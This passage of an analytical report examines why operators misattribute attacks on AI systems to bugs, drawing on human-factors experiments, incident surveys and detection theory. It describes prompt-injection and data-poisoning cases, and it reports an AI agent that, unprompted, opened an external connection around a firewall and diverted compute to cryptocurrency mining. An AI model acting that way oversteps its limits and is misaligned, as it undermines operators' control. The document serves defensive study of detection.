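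A ground proximity warning system alerts pilots that they are about to hit the ground. A collision avoidance system issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway at the correct angle.

| System | What the attacker faked | First response | Later response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground proximity warning | An order to pull up shortly before landing | 20 of 30 pilots broke off the landing | 12 of 30 switched the system off |
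| Collision avoidance | A series of aircraft that did not exist | Most followed the instructions to climb or descend | 15 of 30 turned off the instructions but kept the traffic alerts, 11 put the system on standby, and 4 left it fully on |
| Glideslope | A beam leading to the far end of the runway | 26 of 30 broke off the landing | 25 of those 26 would not trust the beam on another approach |

Across the first two systems, pilots switched off the safety equipment in 23 of 60 cases, or 38%. With collision avoidance, they tolerated four or five false instructions on average before they reduced the alerts. Reducing the alerts is a natural response to a faulty alarm, and it prevents needless and possibly dangerous manoeuvres. During an attack, however, it also disables a protection that the attacker may want disabled. Three of the four pilots who left collision avoidance fully on suspected that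 its warnings were false but thought it riskier to turn them down. The fourth did not know they could be turned down.

Operators of AI systems face a similar choice when a content filter or an anomaly detector keeps raising what look like false alarms. Turning it off stops the alarms whatever the cause, but if the cause is an attacker, the attacker can then take advantage of its absence. It is unknown whether operators would turn it off as often as the pilots did. The pilots flew without a full crew and with unfamiliar controls, although for each attack at least 27 of the 30 said they would have acted the same way in a real aircraft.

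The other experiment did involve AI. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered breast X-rays by adding or removing signs of cancer. The altered images misled an AI diagnosis model in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Five radiologists then labelled 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images.

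Looking for tampering also led radiologists to reject genuine images. In an earlier round, all 100 images were genuine, but the radiologists did not know this, and three of the five labelled between 40% and 45% of them as not real. They had no reliable way to recognise tampering. They had similar trouble in the next round, which included the altered images. One radiologist accepted every genuine image but caught only 35% of the altered ones, and another scored 53% overall, barely better than guessing.

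The percentages are out of date because they depend on the image generator and diagnosis model of 2021. The radiologists also worked from images at reduced resolution, without the patient records that might have exposed a fake in a hospital. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues asked whether an image was real, a question that an operator would first have to think of. Someone who sees only a wrong diagnosis and tries to explain why the AI made it might never examine the image for tampering.

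### Why people keep the first explanation

Four habits of thought could explain much of this behaviour, but none of the experiments isolated any of them. The links below are therefore interpretations, some better supported than others.

The first is anchoring, which means adjusting an initial judgement too little as new evidence arrives. The nurses first assumed that a low reading meant the patient had low blood pressure. None of them clearly abandoned that assumption through three successive alarms, although the patients seemed well.

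Anchoring is only one possible reason. It was right to take the reading seriously after a single alarm, because ignoring a true alarm can kill a patient, and each new alarm came only 90 seconds after the last. The behaviour of individual nurses in the final phase is better evidence. One measured a patient's blood pressure by hand, saw that it did not match the monitor and said that something was wrong with the devices. The nurse then remarked that "the cables are all in the right place" and looked for no other explanation. This nurse had stopped attributing the reading to illness but considered only the kind of equipment fault that nurses meet at work. Another said that the blood pressure system could no longer be trusted, then kept using it.

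Nurses who rejected the readings tended to look for evidence elsewhere. In the final phase, they spent more time at the central screen, which showed all six patients at once. Five nurses measured blood pressure by hand, and four of them rejected the monitors' readings. These numbers are small, and a nurse who already doubted the monitors would also be more likely to measure by hand. Similarly, an engineer who starts with the theory that last night's deployment caused a problem may read every later log entry as evidence about the deployment, though no experiment has tested this.

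Premature closure is the habit of ending the search for an explanation once one seems good enough. It differs from anchoring, in which a person may keep gathering evidence but misjudge it. The ChatGPT user who blamed the previous participant's clipboard apparently closed the search too early, as did the nurses who looked no further than a measurement error. A student in the experiment by Li and colleagues also stopped early, explaining, "I only checked the first few things if they matched". When they did, the student trusted the agent with the rest.

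A true explanation can end an investigation too early. The patient with the hacked infusion pump had received an overdose, and the nurses' monitors did have a technical problem. Both explanations were accurate enough to guide treatment but left out how the problem had arisen. AI failures are easy to explain in the same way. If an agent sends a file to the wrong person because of a prompt injection, an operator could correctly note that "the model chose the wrong recipient", mistake that description for a diagnosis, and close the ticket without looking at the email that contained the instructions.

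People may also grow more confident in a wrong diagnosis when a repair partly works. This is the least well supported of the four, because none of the experiments measured confidence before and after a repair. In the insulin pump emergency, glucose stopped the patient's seizure and raised his blood sugar for a while, so the treatment looked right even though the pump was causing the problem. The physician with the hacked infusion pump said afterwards that they would have fetched the same kind of pump from the next room for the next patient. If both pumps had the same weakness, the replacement might have worked only until the attacker reached it too. Petro Rabigh's restart in June 2017 and OpenAI's return to testing after it repaired its package service may have given similar false reassurance.

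The nurses, by contrast, did not receive even partial confirmation. The simulated attacker could not see the patients' true condition, so the displayed pressure stayed low however much medication a nurse gave. The actors playing the patients had instructions to complain of headaches and dizziness when a nurse raised the dose, and some did. Four nurses continued the treatment even though it was visibly failing. A more capable attacker could have let the reading improve a little after each dose, which would have made the wrong diagnosis much harder to give up.

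An AI operator can get such misleading feedback even if the attacker does nothing to produce it. Suppose someone has poisoned part of the data a company regularly uses to retrain its fraud detector. The operator sees accuracy fall, suspects drift and retrains the model on more recent data, which happens to contain fewer poisoned examples. Accuracy partly recovers, and the operator concludes that drift was the cause. The problem is general, because retraining, restarting and reverting to an older version can all relieve the symptoms of an attack.

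The last habit is judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A person who can't remember any attack on the equipment may not consider one. All three physicians were unaware that hacked devices could harm patients. One said that assessing the technology was "not even on my radar", and the physician with the infusion pump had never realised that such an attack was possible. They never considered an attack as a possible cause, so more evidence about the patient would not have helped.

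The nurses had no similar case to draw on either, and all of them told the researchers they had never experienced anything like it. They were used to ordinary trouble, and one nurse who continued treatment dismissed the simultaneous drops in blood pressure, saying "sometimes that's just the way it is". An engineer who has dealt with hundreds of bad deployments but never a poisoned dataset is in much the same position. The rarity of attacks may also make them harder to spot in other ways.

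Knowing about hacking in general does not seem to be enough to make people suspect an attack. The physicians were at a cybersecurity conference, and most of the people who submitted insecure code had security training. Both groups presumably knew that attackers exist, but they may not have known of an attack on the particular tool they were using. Li and colleagues found that people who had heard of or experienced problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something wrong in 9.5% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the rest. Li and colleagues had asked about any incorrect or unexpected behaviour, so the difference may reflect a general wariness of AI rather than a memory of attacks.

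Skill at the task did not reliably help people notice tampering either. The radiologist who caught the most altered images had seven years of experience in breast imaging, while the one who caught the fewest had 14. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, programming expertise was only weakly related to the number of flaws people missed, and the relationship could easily have been due to chance. Li and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other users, 6.8% against 9.6% in the disclaimer group. They attribute this to experts concentrating on the quality of an agent's work and assuming it was done honestly. The gap is too small to show that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks.

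Unlike all these participants, operators are experts on the machine that has failed. They can read logs and compare versions, and can often spend hours on a problem that the nurses had to solve in minutes. This should make it easier for them to discover an attack once they suspect one. But they also know many more ways the machine can break by itself, so they may take longer to run out of innocent explanations.

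## Is "bug" a reasonable first guess?

"Bug" is usually a reasonable first guess, because most failures of deployed AI systems probably have innocent causes. It is a weaker reason to stop investigating, since an attack can be unlikely and still worth checking for. The likelihood of an attack depends first on the base rate, the share of all failures that are caused by attacks, which nobody has measured for AI systems.

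### How common are attacks on AI systems?

The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), which asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had. Only five of them (3.6% of all participants) described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as botnets, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

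Even some of the five are doubtful. In two, image recognition errors led self-driving vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and the people who reported these cases doubted that anyone had intended this. In another, job seekers spammed a system to improve their chances. The last two were cases of poisoning, one of them described only vaguely. In the other, a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

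The 3.6% is a share of participants, and a participant who remembered one attack may also have dealt with hundreds of bugs, so the share of failures caused by attacks could be far lower. The survey also predates the wide use of language-model agents, which attackers can reach through any web page or email the agent reads. Grosse and colleagues add that about 35 participants were academics without industry experience, so the survey may understate how often practitioners encounter attacks.

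Public databases of AI incidents contain few attacks of this kind either. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) checked two of them in September 2022 for *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. Of the 15 case studies in MITRE's catalogue, only the poisoning of the chatbot Tay was a real-world attack of a type that researchers study. The AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced repository of media reports (Booth, 2026, in TIME), had tagged four incidents as deliberate or expected. Only one clearly qualified, a case of data poisoning that affected an image search. The other three were a stock market crash, a blockchain problem and a deepfake made as a public warning.

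The AI Incident Database has grown quickly since then. The security blog RockCyber, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *AI Incident Roundup*, by the database's editor (Atherton, 2026), lists 148 more entries added between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. Eleven of them are grouped under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and only some of those are attacks on an AI system. In one, someone hid a prompt injection in a Brazilian labour-court petition to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. In another, a user of the social network X reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that induced a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Others involve agents that misbehaved on their own, or criminals who used AI against someone else.

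The same database also gives much higher figures, but they include many incidents in which the operator has no failure to diagnose. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51% of the reported incidents as intentional and 35% as the work of malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, such as a criminal cloning a voice to deceive a relative. In these cases, the AI system works as the criminal wants.

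No database of this kind can provide the base rate, because newspapers rarely report a failed deployment or a corrupted batch of data. The collection therefore omits nearly all bugs as well as most attacks. Atherton also warns that the size of each group partly reflects what the editors chose to research. One set of entries comes from Kosovo because he searched for older local reports there.

The rate must also differ between systems. An agent that reads strangers' emails gives attackers more opportunities than a forecasting model that only employees can use. Many of Grosse and colleagues' participants reasoned this way, and their most common argument against worrying about poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. The sabotaged labels are a counterexample, because the people responsible had legitimate access. Grosse and colleagues also found that an organisation's size,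 sector and years of using machine learning didn't predict whether it had experienced circumventions, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a connection.

### Attacks filed as bugs

Using past incidents to justify a guess about the next one is partly circular. Each time operators file an attack as a bug, the next operator who checks the records has a little more reason to expect a bug.

Suppose a company has 1,000 failures in a year, of which 30 are attacks, and its staff recognise ten of these. Its records will show that 1% of failures were attacks, when the true share was 3%. If the staff respond by investigating fewer failures the next year, they may recognise only five attacks, and the recorded share will fall to 0.5% even though attackers are as active as before. To correct the figure, the company would have to divide the recorded share by the fraction of attacks its staff recognise,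 and it doesn't know that fraction.

The survey has the same weakness, because it could count only the incidents that participants had identified as circumventions. Some participants did not distinguish sharply between attacks and accidental failures. Six people who considered evasion relevant to their work did not see it as a security matter, and one suggested that "it may be a case of overfitting", meaning that a model has learned its training examples too closely.

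Musser and colleagues call MITRE's collection a likely "severe undercount", mainly because companies don't want publicity for successful attacks. They add that a company might never find out about an attack, since many security teams lack the machine learning expertise to recognise some attacks, and a company may prefer not to learn about weaknesses it would then have to deal with.

A lack of recorded attacks doesn't show that hidden attacks are common, since it could equally mean that there were no attacks. The undercount would also have to be very large to make "bug" a bad first guess. If a company attributes 0.1% of its failures to attacks but its staff miss nine out of ten attacks, the true share is still only 1%.

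A company could estimate what share of its closed bug tickets were actually attacks by choosing tickets at random and investigating them as thoroughly as suspected attacks. If it examined 100 and found no attacks, it could be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 3% of the tickets. This works only if attacks leave traces that a thorough investigation would find, and if the company has kept those traces.

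### How far a clue should move the estimate

The base rate is only the starting point. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise it when evidence arrives, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. If 1% of failures are attacks, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. A clue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often the clue appears when the cause is an attack than when it is something innocent. The rule is then a single multiplication:

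odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Suppose an operator finds a clue that is 20 times more likely under an attack than under a bug. The clue raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. Although this is strong evidence, a bug is still about five times as likely as an attack, so the operator would be right to say "probably a bug". A second, independent clue that is 10 times more likely under an attack would raise the odds to 200:99, a probability of about 67%.

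The result depends heavily on the base rate, as the table shows for the same two clues.

| Share of failures that are attacks | Probability of an attack after the first clue | After both clues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 17% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% |
| 5% | 51% | 91% |

Two operators can therefore reasonably disagree about the same evidence if one runs a public-facing agent and the other an internal forecasting tool. The circularity also leads companies to underestimate the chance of an attack. A company that trusts its own record of 1% attacks when the true share is 5% will put the probability of an attack at 17% after the first clue, when it should be about 50%.

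The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent both among attacks and among innocent failures, so that within each group the first clue doesn't make the second any likelier. Two monitoring tools that both react to one unusual network connection provide little more evidence than one tool. If the second alert was bound to follow the first, an operator who multiplies by 20 and then by 10 raises the estimate to 67% when it should have stayed at 17%.

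The ratios of 20 and 10 are invented for the example, and which clues deserve high ratios is a separate question. Even without real figures, the rule shows that a clue is weak evidence of an attack if innocent causes produce it just as often. The scanning at OpenAI in June 2026, for example, had a likelihood ratio close to 1 because it happened during a test of hacking ability. By the same rule, Callum McMahon's initial doubt that malware had frozen his laptop was sound, given that he hadn't looked at anything yet.

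### When an investigation pays

Deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to do. In *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis tested these decisions separately in experiments on phishing (fraud by deceptive email). People decided whether an email was phishing in one task and what to do with it in another. Someone can reasonably think an email is probably genuine and still not open the attachment.

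Whether an operator should investigate a failure depends on the costs. Suppose an investigation costs $20,000 and, if there is an attack, averts a loss of $500,000. It is worthwhile on average when the probability of an attack exceeds 20,000 divided by 500,000, or 4%. At a base rate of 1%, investigating every failure would cost more than it saves. After the first clue, the probability is 17%, and the investigation averts an expected loss of about $84,000, more than four times its cost. The operator should then investigate, even though the most likely finding is a bug. A clue only slightly more than four times as likely under an attack as under a bug would be enough to justify the investigation.

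Using the same figures, suppose there are 1,000 failures in a year, including ten attacks, and a clue appears in 80% of attacks and 4% of innocent failures, a ratio of 20. The clue would appear in eight attacks and about 40 innocent failures. Under this policy, investigating those 48 would cost a little under $1 million and avert $4 million in losses. Investigating all 1,000 would cost $20 million and avert $5 million.

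About five out of six of these worthwhile investigations would find no attack. A manager who judged them one at a time might think the team was nearly always wrong and cut its budget.

In practice, the threshold for a full investigation may be higher. If an investigation has only an even chance of stopping the attack, the threshold doubles to 8%. It also rises if engineers must delay repairing a fault that is harming customers while they look for an attacker. If the base rate is only 0.1%, the first clue raises the probability of an attack to just 2%, and the full investigation is no longer worthwhile.

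Cheaper precautions are worth taking at much lower probabilities of attack. Saving a copy of the logs before restarting a system might cost $100 and reduce the eventual loss from an attack by a tenth, or $50,000. This is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 0.2%, so at a base rate of 1% the operator should save the logs after every failure, even without specific evidence of an attack.

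### Why a sensible operator can miss most rare attacks

An operator who aims only to be right as often as possible will miss most rare attacks. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of making decisions on uncertain evidence, explains why. The John Templeton Foundation traces the theory to a 1947 radar memorandum by the mathematician Jess Marcum for the RAND Corporation. A radar operator must decide whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft or noise, much as an AI operator must decide whether a strange failure is an attack or a fault.

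Suppose the operator scores each failure by how suspicious it looks. The scores of faults form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of attacks form a curve of the same width centred on a higher number. The distance between the two centres is the operator's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, attacks look no different from faults. If d′ is 2, attacks usually look more suspicious, but the curves still overlap, so some faults look more suspicious than some attacks.

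The operator also needs a criterion, the score above which they treat a failure as an attack. Lowering the criterion catches more attacks but also puts more faults under suspicion. Sensitivity depends on how good the operator's information and skill are, while the criterion is a choice about how to use them. The criterion that minimises the average cost of mistakes is:

best criterion = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

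Here ln is the natural logarithm, and β is the odds of a fault rather than an attack, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a missed attack. As attacks become rarer, β rises, and so does the best criterion. The table gives the results for an operator whose sensitivity is 2.

| Share of failures that are attacks | Cost of a missed attack | Best criterion | Attacks caught | Innocent failures treated as attacks |
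| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 24 times a false alarm | 1.7 | 61% | 4.4% |

The operator is equally skilled in all three rows. When attacks make up 1% of cases instead of half, the best criterion catches about 10% of them instead of 84%. An operator who kept the old criterion would catch eight of the ten attacks in 1,000 failures, but would also treat about 157 faults as attacks. With the higher criterion, the operator makes barely fewer than the ten mistakes that would result from never suspecting an attack.

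A careful operator may therefore detect few attacks, if a missed attack costs no more than a false alarm. But a missed attack usually costs far more. The third row uses the costs from the earlier example, in which investigating a real attack saves $480,000 after expenses and investigating a fault wastes $20,000. The best criterion is then lower, and the operator catches 61% of attacks but raises about 43 false alarms in every 1,000 failures. A company that praises its engineers only for correct diagnoses is in effect encouraging them to use the criterion in the second row.

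The circularity can make this much worse. An operator in the second row catches about one attack per 1,000 failures, so the recorded base rate will be 0.1%. If the operator adjusts the criterion to that figure the next year, the criterion rises to about 4.5 and the operator catches fewer than 1% of attacks, even though each step was reasonable given the records.

### Experiments with rare attacks

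People become worse at finding things that are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In simulated airport screening, people miss far more weapons when 2% of bags contain one than when half do. They mostly keep their ability to tell weapons from harmless items but demand more evidence before reporting one, much as they should according to signal detection theory.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested whether this also happens with cyberattacks, though no AI system was involved. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (three, 15 or 60 per person). Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy declined logarithmically as attacks became rarer, most steeply at the lowest rates.

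The experiment had only 33 participants, all of them students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a post by a security company that sells training against phishing. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for the rarest attacks is based on only about 33 malicious emails in total.

Later studies give mixed support. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, also found that people did worse when phishing was rare, but in their experiment rarity reduced sensitivity. Participants detected phishing at close to chance levels throughout and were overconfident. In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the effect using real emails, and more of them, at phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, criterion or missed attacks.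 At a rate of 1%, though, each participant sees so few attacks that an experiment can easily miss a real difference.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. The review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* cites work by Redmiles and colleagues in which users were 59% less likely to click on spam in countries where spam was more prevalent. This fits the prevalence effect, but countries differ in many other ways that could explain the difference.

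The right remedy depends on whether the rarity of attacks changes people's criterion or their sensitivity. If people see the signs but demand too much evidence, a company can help by reducing the consequences for those who raise false alarms. If rarity makes people worse at seeing the signs, encouraging them to report won't be enough, and they will need better information or practice.

Sawyer and Hancock point out a consequence they call the prevalence paradox. A good filter removes most attacks before anyone sees them, so the few that get through reach people who no longer expect any. They also suggest that an attacker could exploit this by keeping attacks rare. An AI company that blocks nearly all prompt injections could have the same problem with the rest, because its engineers would see thousands of ordinary model errors for each injection that succeeded.

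The comparison with AI operators is loose, because an email user judges a message within seconds, while an engineer may spend a day investigating one failure.

Rarity can also affect automated detectors, because people label the examples that train them. Holmes, Martin and Trueblood (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems, using a field experiment on the medical-image platform DiagnosUs. They warn that labellers miss more of the rare cases, such as fraud or medical abnormalities, and that these mistakes can pass into models trained on the labels. If a company trained an automatic triage tool on its old tickets, the tool would likewise learn to classify as bugs the attacks that engineers had missed.

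### Faults that looked like attacks

Lowering the criterion also causes more false alarms, because people sometimes see intent where there is none. Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays were fake. In every 1,000 images, a reader as suspicious as three of the five radiologists were at first would reject about 400 genuine ones and find at most ten fakes.

One of Grosse and colleagues' participants described a fault that closely resembled poisoning. A new version of a model performed worse than the previous one because a single family of malware was over-represented in the data. An attacker might well cause this by flooding a security company with samples, but the participant blamed a badly configured filter. The problem still affected the model's deployment.

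During Claude's run of bugs in August and September 2025, some users suspected Anthropic, rather than an outside attacker, of deliberately reducing the model's quality. Willison (2025) noted that a status notice from Anthropic directly addressed these accusations. In its postmortem of 17 September, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributed the problems to the bugs alone.

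The bugs' effects could easily look like a deliberate policy. Once the routing bug had sent someone's request to the wrong kind of server, their later messages were likely to go there too, so one customer could get poor answers repeatedly while another had no trouble. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted, but misrouted traffic never exceeded 0.18% of requests to the affected model on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who compared platforms might have concluded that Anthropic was giving its own users worse service to save money.

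Another bug, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. That looks very much like an intruder hiding from engineers.

Anthropic was investigating itself and had an interest in the answer. But it published technical details that outsiders could assess, including code that reproduced the underlying fault in the chip software, and it admitted that it could not reproduce this bug on one of the possibly affected models. The case for an innocent cause is strong but incomplete. The users' suspicions did less harm than one might expect, because their descriptions of what had changed helped the company isolate the bugs, whatever they believed about its motives.

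*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes an alert that the team first handled as a conventional security incident. Early one morning, a firewall flagged the servers on which the agent was training for attempts to reach internal network resources and for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected "misconfigured egress controls or external compromise." Egress controls are the rules on what a server may send out, so the team was still considering an ordinary configuration error as well as an attack.

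Both theories were reasonable. Criminals do break into servers to mine cryptocurrency, and one of Grosse and colleagues' participants wrote that crypto-miners had hit their organisation "pretty hard". But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Without being instructed to, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall, and had diverted processors to mining.

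There was no attacker, but "bug" doesn't describe the incident well either. The agent had learned to mine during training, and no faulty line of code caused it. The first diagnosis was wrong, but because the team took the alerts seriously, the firewall's records reached people who could match them with the agent's actions. *Let It Flow* doesn't report how long the team spent on the wrong diagnosis. If the team had settled on an outside intruder and only changed the passwords, the agent would still have been running on the same servers.

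## Why do organisations send AI misbehaviour to engineers instead of security staff?

Alibaba's team treated its mining agent as a security problem from the start because a firewall had flagged the activity. Most odd behaviour by AI systems doesn't trigger a firewall alert. Operators learn of it when a user complains about an answer, and the complaint goes to the engineers responsible for the system's answers. Security staff hear about it only if one of those engineers suspects an attack.

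### The path of a complaint

Suppose a travel company runs an assistant that reads guests' reviews to answer questions about hotels. Someone has hidden an instruction in a review, and the assistant now gives out a fraudster's phone number as the hotel's booking line. A customer calls it, becomes suspicious and complains that the assistant gave the wrong number.

| Who decides | What they know | What the company rewards | Likely decision |
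| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support agent | The complaint and perhaps a screenshot | Quick replies and closed tickets | Apologise, give the right number and tag the ticket "wrong answer" |
| Engineer on the model team | The assistant's answer, and what it answers on a second try | Accuracy, new features and a working service | Conclude that the model made up a number, and add the case to a test set |
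| Security analyst | Logins, network traffic and malware alerts, all of them normal | Stopping intrusions without too many false alarms | None, because nobody has forwarded the ticket |

The company is hypothetical, but each decision in the table would be sensible. Language models make up phone numbers, and the assistant may not use the same review when the engineer repeats the question. The attack would be visible only in the text of the review, which the support agent and the analyst never see and the engineer has no particular reason to read.

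Few reports of attacks would reach security staff after both handovers. If support agents pass on half of the complaints caused by attacks, and engineers refer a tenth of those to security, then security staff see 5% of them. In a survey, Grosse and colleagues found that the number of defences in an organisation depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought an attack was. A company that filters out these reports will underestimate both.

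### What practitioners told researchers

Four studies of practitioners help explain why so few of the people who handle reports of AI misbehaviour would suspect an attack. The earliest is *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), in which Microsoft researchers interviewed people at 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of infrastructure security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare.

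Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried most about targeted phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the large companies that publish popular machine learning libraries had already hardened them. One organisation that rented its machine learning from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle security.

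So an engineer who did refer a strange failure to security in 2020 would often have reached someone who didn't know what to do with it. The interviews don't show how often engineers did this, because the researchers asked only about failures caused by attackers.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw one of their own machine learning projects and mark where someone could attack it. Most held PhDs and knew machine learning well, but many described attacks on a model as if they were ordinary break-ins. When one participant considered poisoning, he said that an attacker "would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure", although the attacker could upload bad data as a user. Another began to discuss evasion and ended up talking about who had the access keys.

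Most of the attacks in Microsoft's 2019 catalogue need no break-in. An engineer who thinks every attack starts with one could easily check the access logs, find nothing and go back to looking for a bug.

Seven of the 15 participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models, and four put the responsibility on someone else, such as another team or the client. One worked on a service that let the public upload images, but he had not seen much abuse of it, so poisoning was "not really a concern" to him. Bieringer and colleagues accept that harmful attacks may have been rare. However, a participant in cybersecurity had seen plenty of criminals commit partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it.

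The most direct evidence about complaints comes from *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), for which Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. They recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning. Only one had tested a model's resistance to attack, and none monitored deployed models for attacks. Several tracked accuracy or compared new data with old, which might reveal heavy poisoning but would probably miss a few altered inputs. Some relied on customers to report errors, so an attack would reach the team already labelled as an error. One, who worked on speech recognition, said that when a client noticed errors, "we look into this and see what's going on".

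The participants also disagreed about whose job it was to protect a model. One said "It's not my problem, actually" and assigned it to a security programmer, while another thought a bug caused by an attack would be for web developers to handle. A data scientist and manager in banking counted on the security team as "a first line of defense", but called it "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. These views, together with those of the analysts who trusted the libraries, suggest that each side may assume the other is watching the model.

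Mink and colleagues caution that people who find work on Upwork may not represent the profession. Freelancers may also know less about a client's security team than permanent employees do, so the interviews could make the teams seem more isolated than they are.

The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed twelve professionals online, five of whom had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not significantly with education or experience in machine learning. If that is right, security staff are more likely to suspect an attack than the engineers who receive the complaints.

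The difference is much less certain than it sounds. The p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance if none existed, was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning. The usual cut-off of 0.05 falls between them, and with 12 people, one different answer could move either figure across it. Kakkad and colleagues recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the survey may describe attitudes from some years before its publication. In the academic half of the study, 15 students tried to manipulate small AI systems in two security exercises. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated.

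Some of the gaps practitioners described in 2020 have since narrowed. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues asked for a searchable catalogue of attacks on machine learning and a way to score their severity. MITRE ATLAS now provides the catalogue, and Microsoft has published a severity scale for its own products. Agents have also made some attacks easier to recognise as security problems, because an agent sending a file to a stranger looks more like a data breach than a classifier mislabelling an image does. None of the four studies shows whether companies now forward more complaints to security staff.

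### Why an informed engineer might still keep the ticket

Better knowledge would solve only part of the problem, because the way companies organise their work also does much to keep tickets with engineers. In a poisoning attack, the bad data enter during collection, but the damage appears only after another team has trained and released the model. Several data scientists interviewed by Mink and colleagues didn't know how their data had been gathered or protected, and a data engineer didn't know what the models would be used for. The person who sees the symptom may therefore have no access to the evidence and not know who does. Knowledge can be similarly scattered within a single AI company, as knowledge of the agents' message board was at OpenAI.

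Severity scales add to the problem. Software companies commonly rank incidents by how many customers have lost service and for how long. The fraudulent phone number would rank near the bottom of such a scale, since the assistant is running and only one customer has complained. Microsoft's severity scale for AI vulnerabilities, by contrast, rates a prompt injection as "Critical" if it steals another user's data without any action by the victim, even if every service stays up. A ticket that the security team would treat as urgent could therefore rank as trivial on the scale used by the engineers, who usually see it first.

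A security team's software may not flag anything unusual either. These teams collect records of logins, network connections and newly started programs in a central system that searches for suspicious patterns. An injected instruction is ordinary text, and an assistant that obeys it may use only permissions it already has. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues called machine learning environments "illegible" to security analysts and recommended that developers send important model events to the analysts' systems. Six years later, most of the deployed agents that Microsoft's testers attacked still lacked a view of the whole session.

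Engineers are also under pressure to get the service working. Reverting to yesterday's model may take minutes, but treating the problem as an attack means finding out what else the attacker has reached and isolating the affected systems. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues point out that isolation is particularly difficult for machine learning because other parts of a product depend on the model and can break if it is shut down. An engineer who suspects an attack but can't prove it therefore has to decide whether to interrupt the service for a threat that may not exist.

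Security work loses out to other priorities even before anything goes wrong. One of Mink and colleagues' participants said that short deadlines left neither time nor energy to develop defences. When Bieringer and colleagues asked which goals appeared on their companies' AI checklists, 13 of 14 participants named performance and only six named security. These answers concern the development of AI systems, but a company that puts performance ahead of security during development is unlikely to do the opposite during an outage.

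Finally, organisations may have an incentive to treat an attack as a bug. A suspected breach may involve lawyers, insurers, regulators and worried customers, while a bug usually needs only a fix and perhaps an apology. Data protection laws weaken this incentive somewhat, since a company may have to report a leak of personal data whether an attacker or an accident caused it. None of the four studies measured whether the incentive changes how engineers label failures, so evidence for this is thin. The closest evidence is that two large multinationals refused to take part in Bieringer and colleagues' interviews after internal risk assessments. Companies that are reluctant to discuss AI security with researchers may be even more reluctant to announce an attack.

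### How AI vendors classify the same reports

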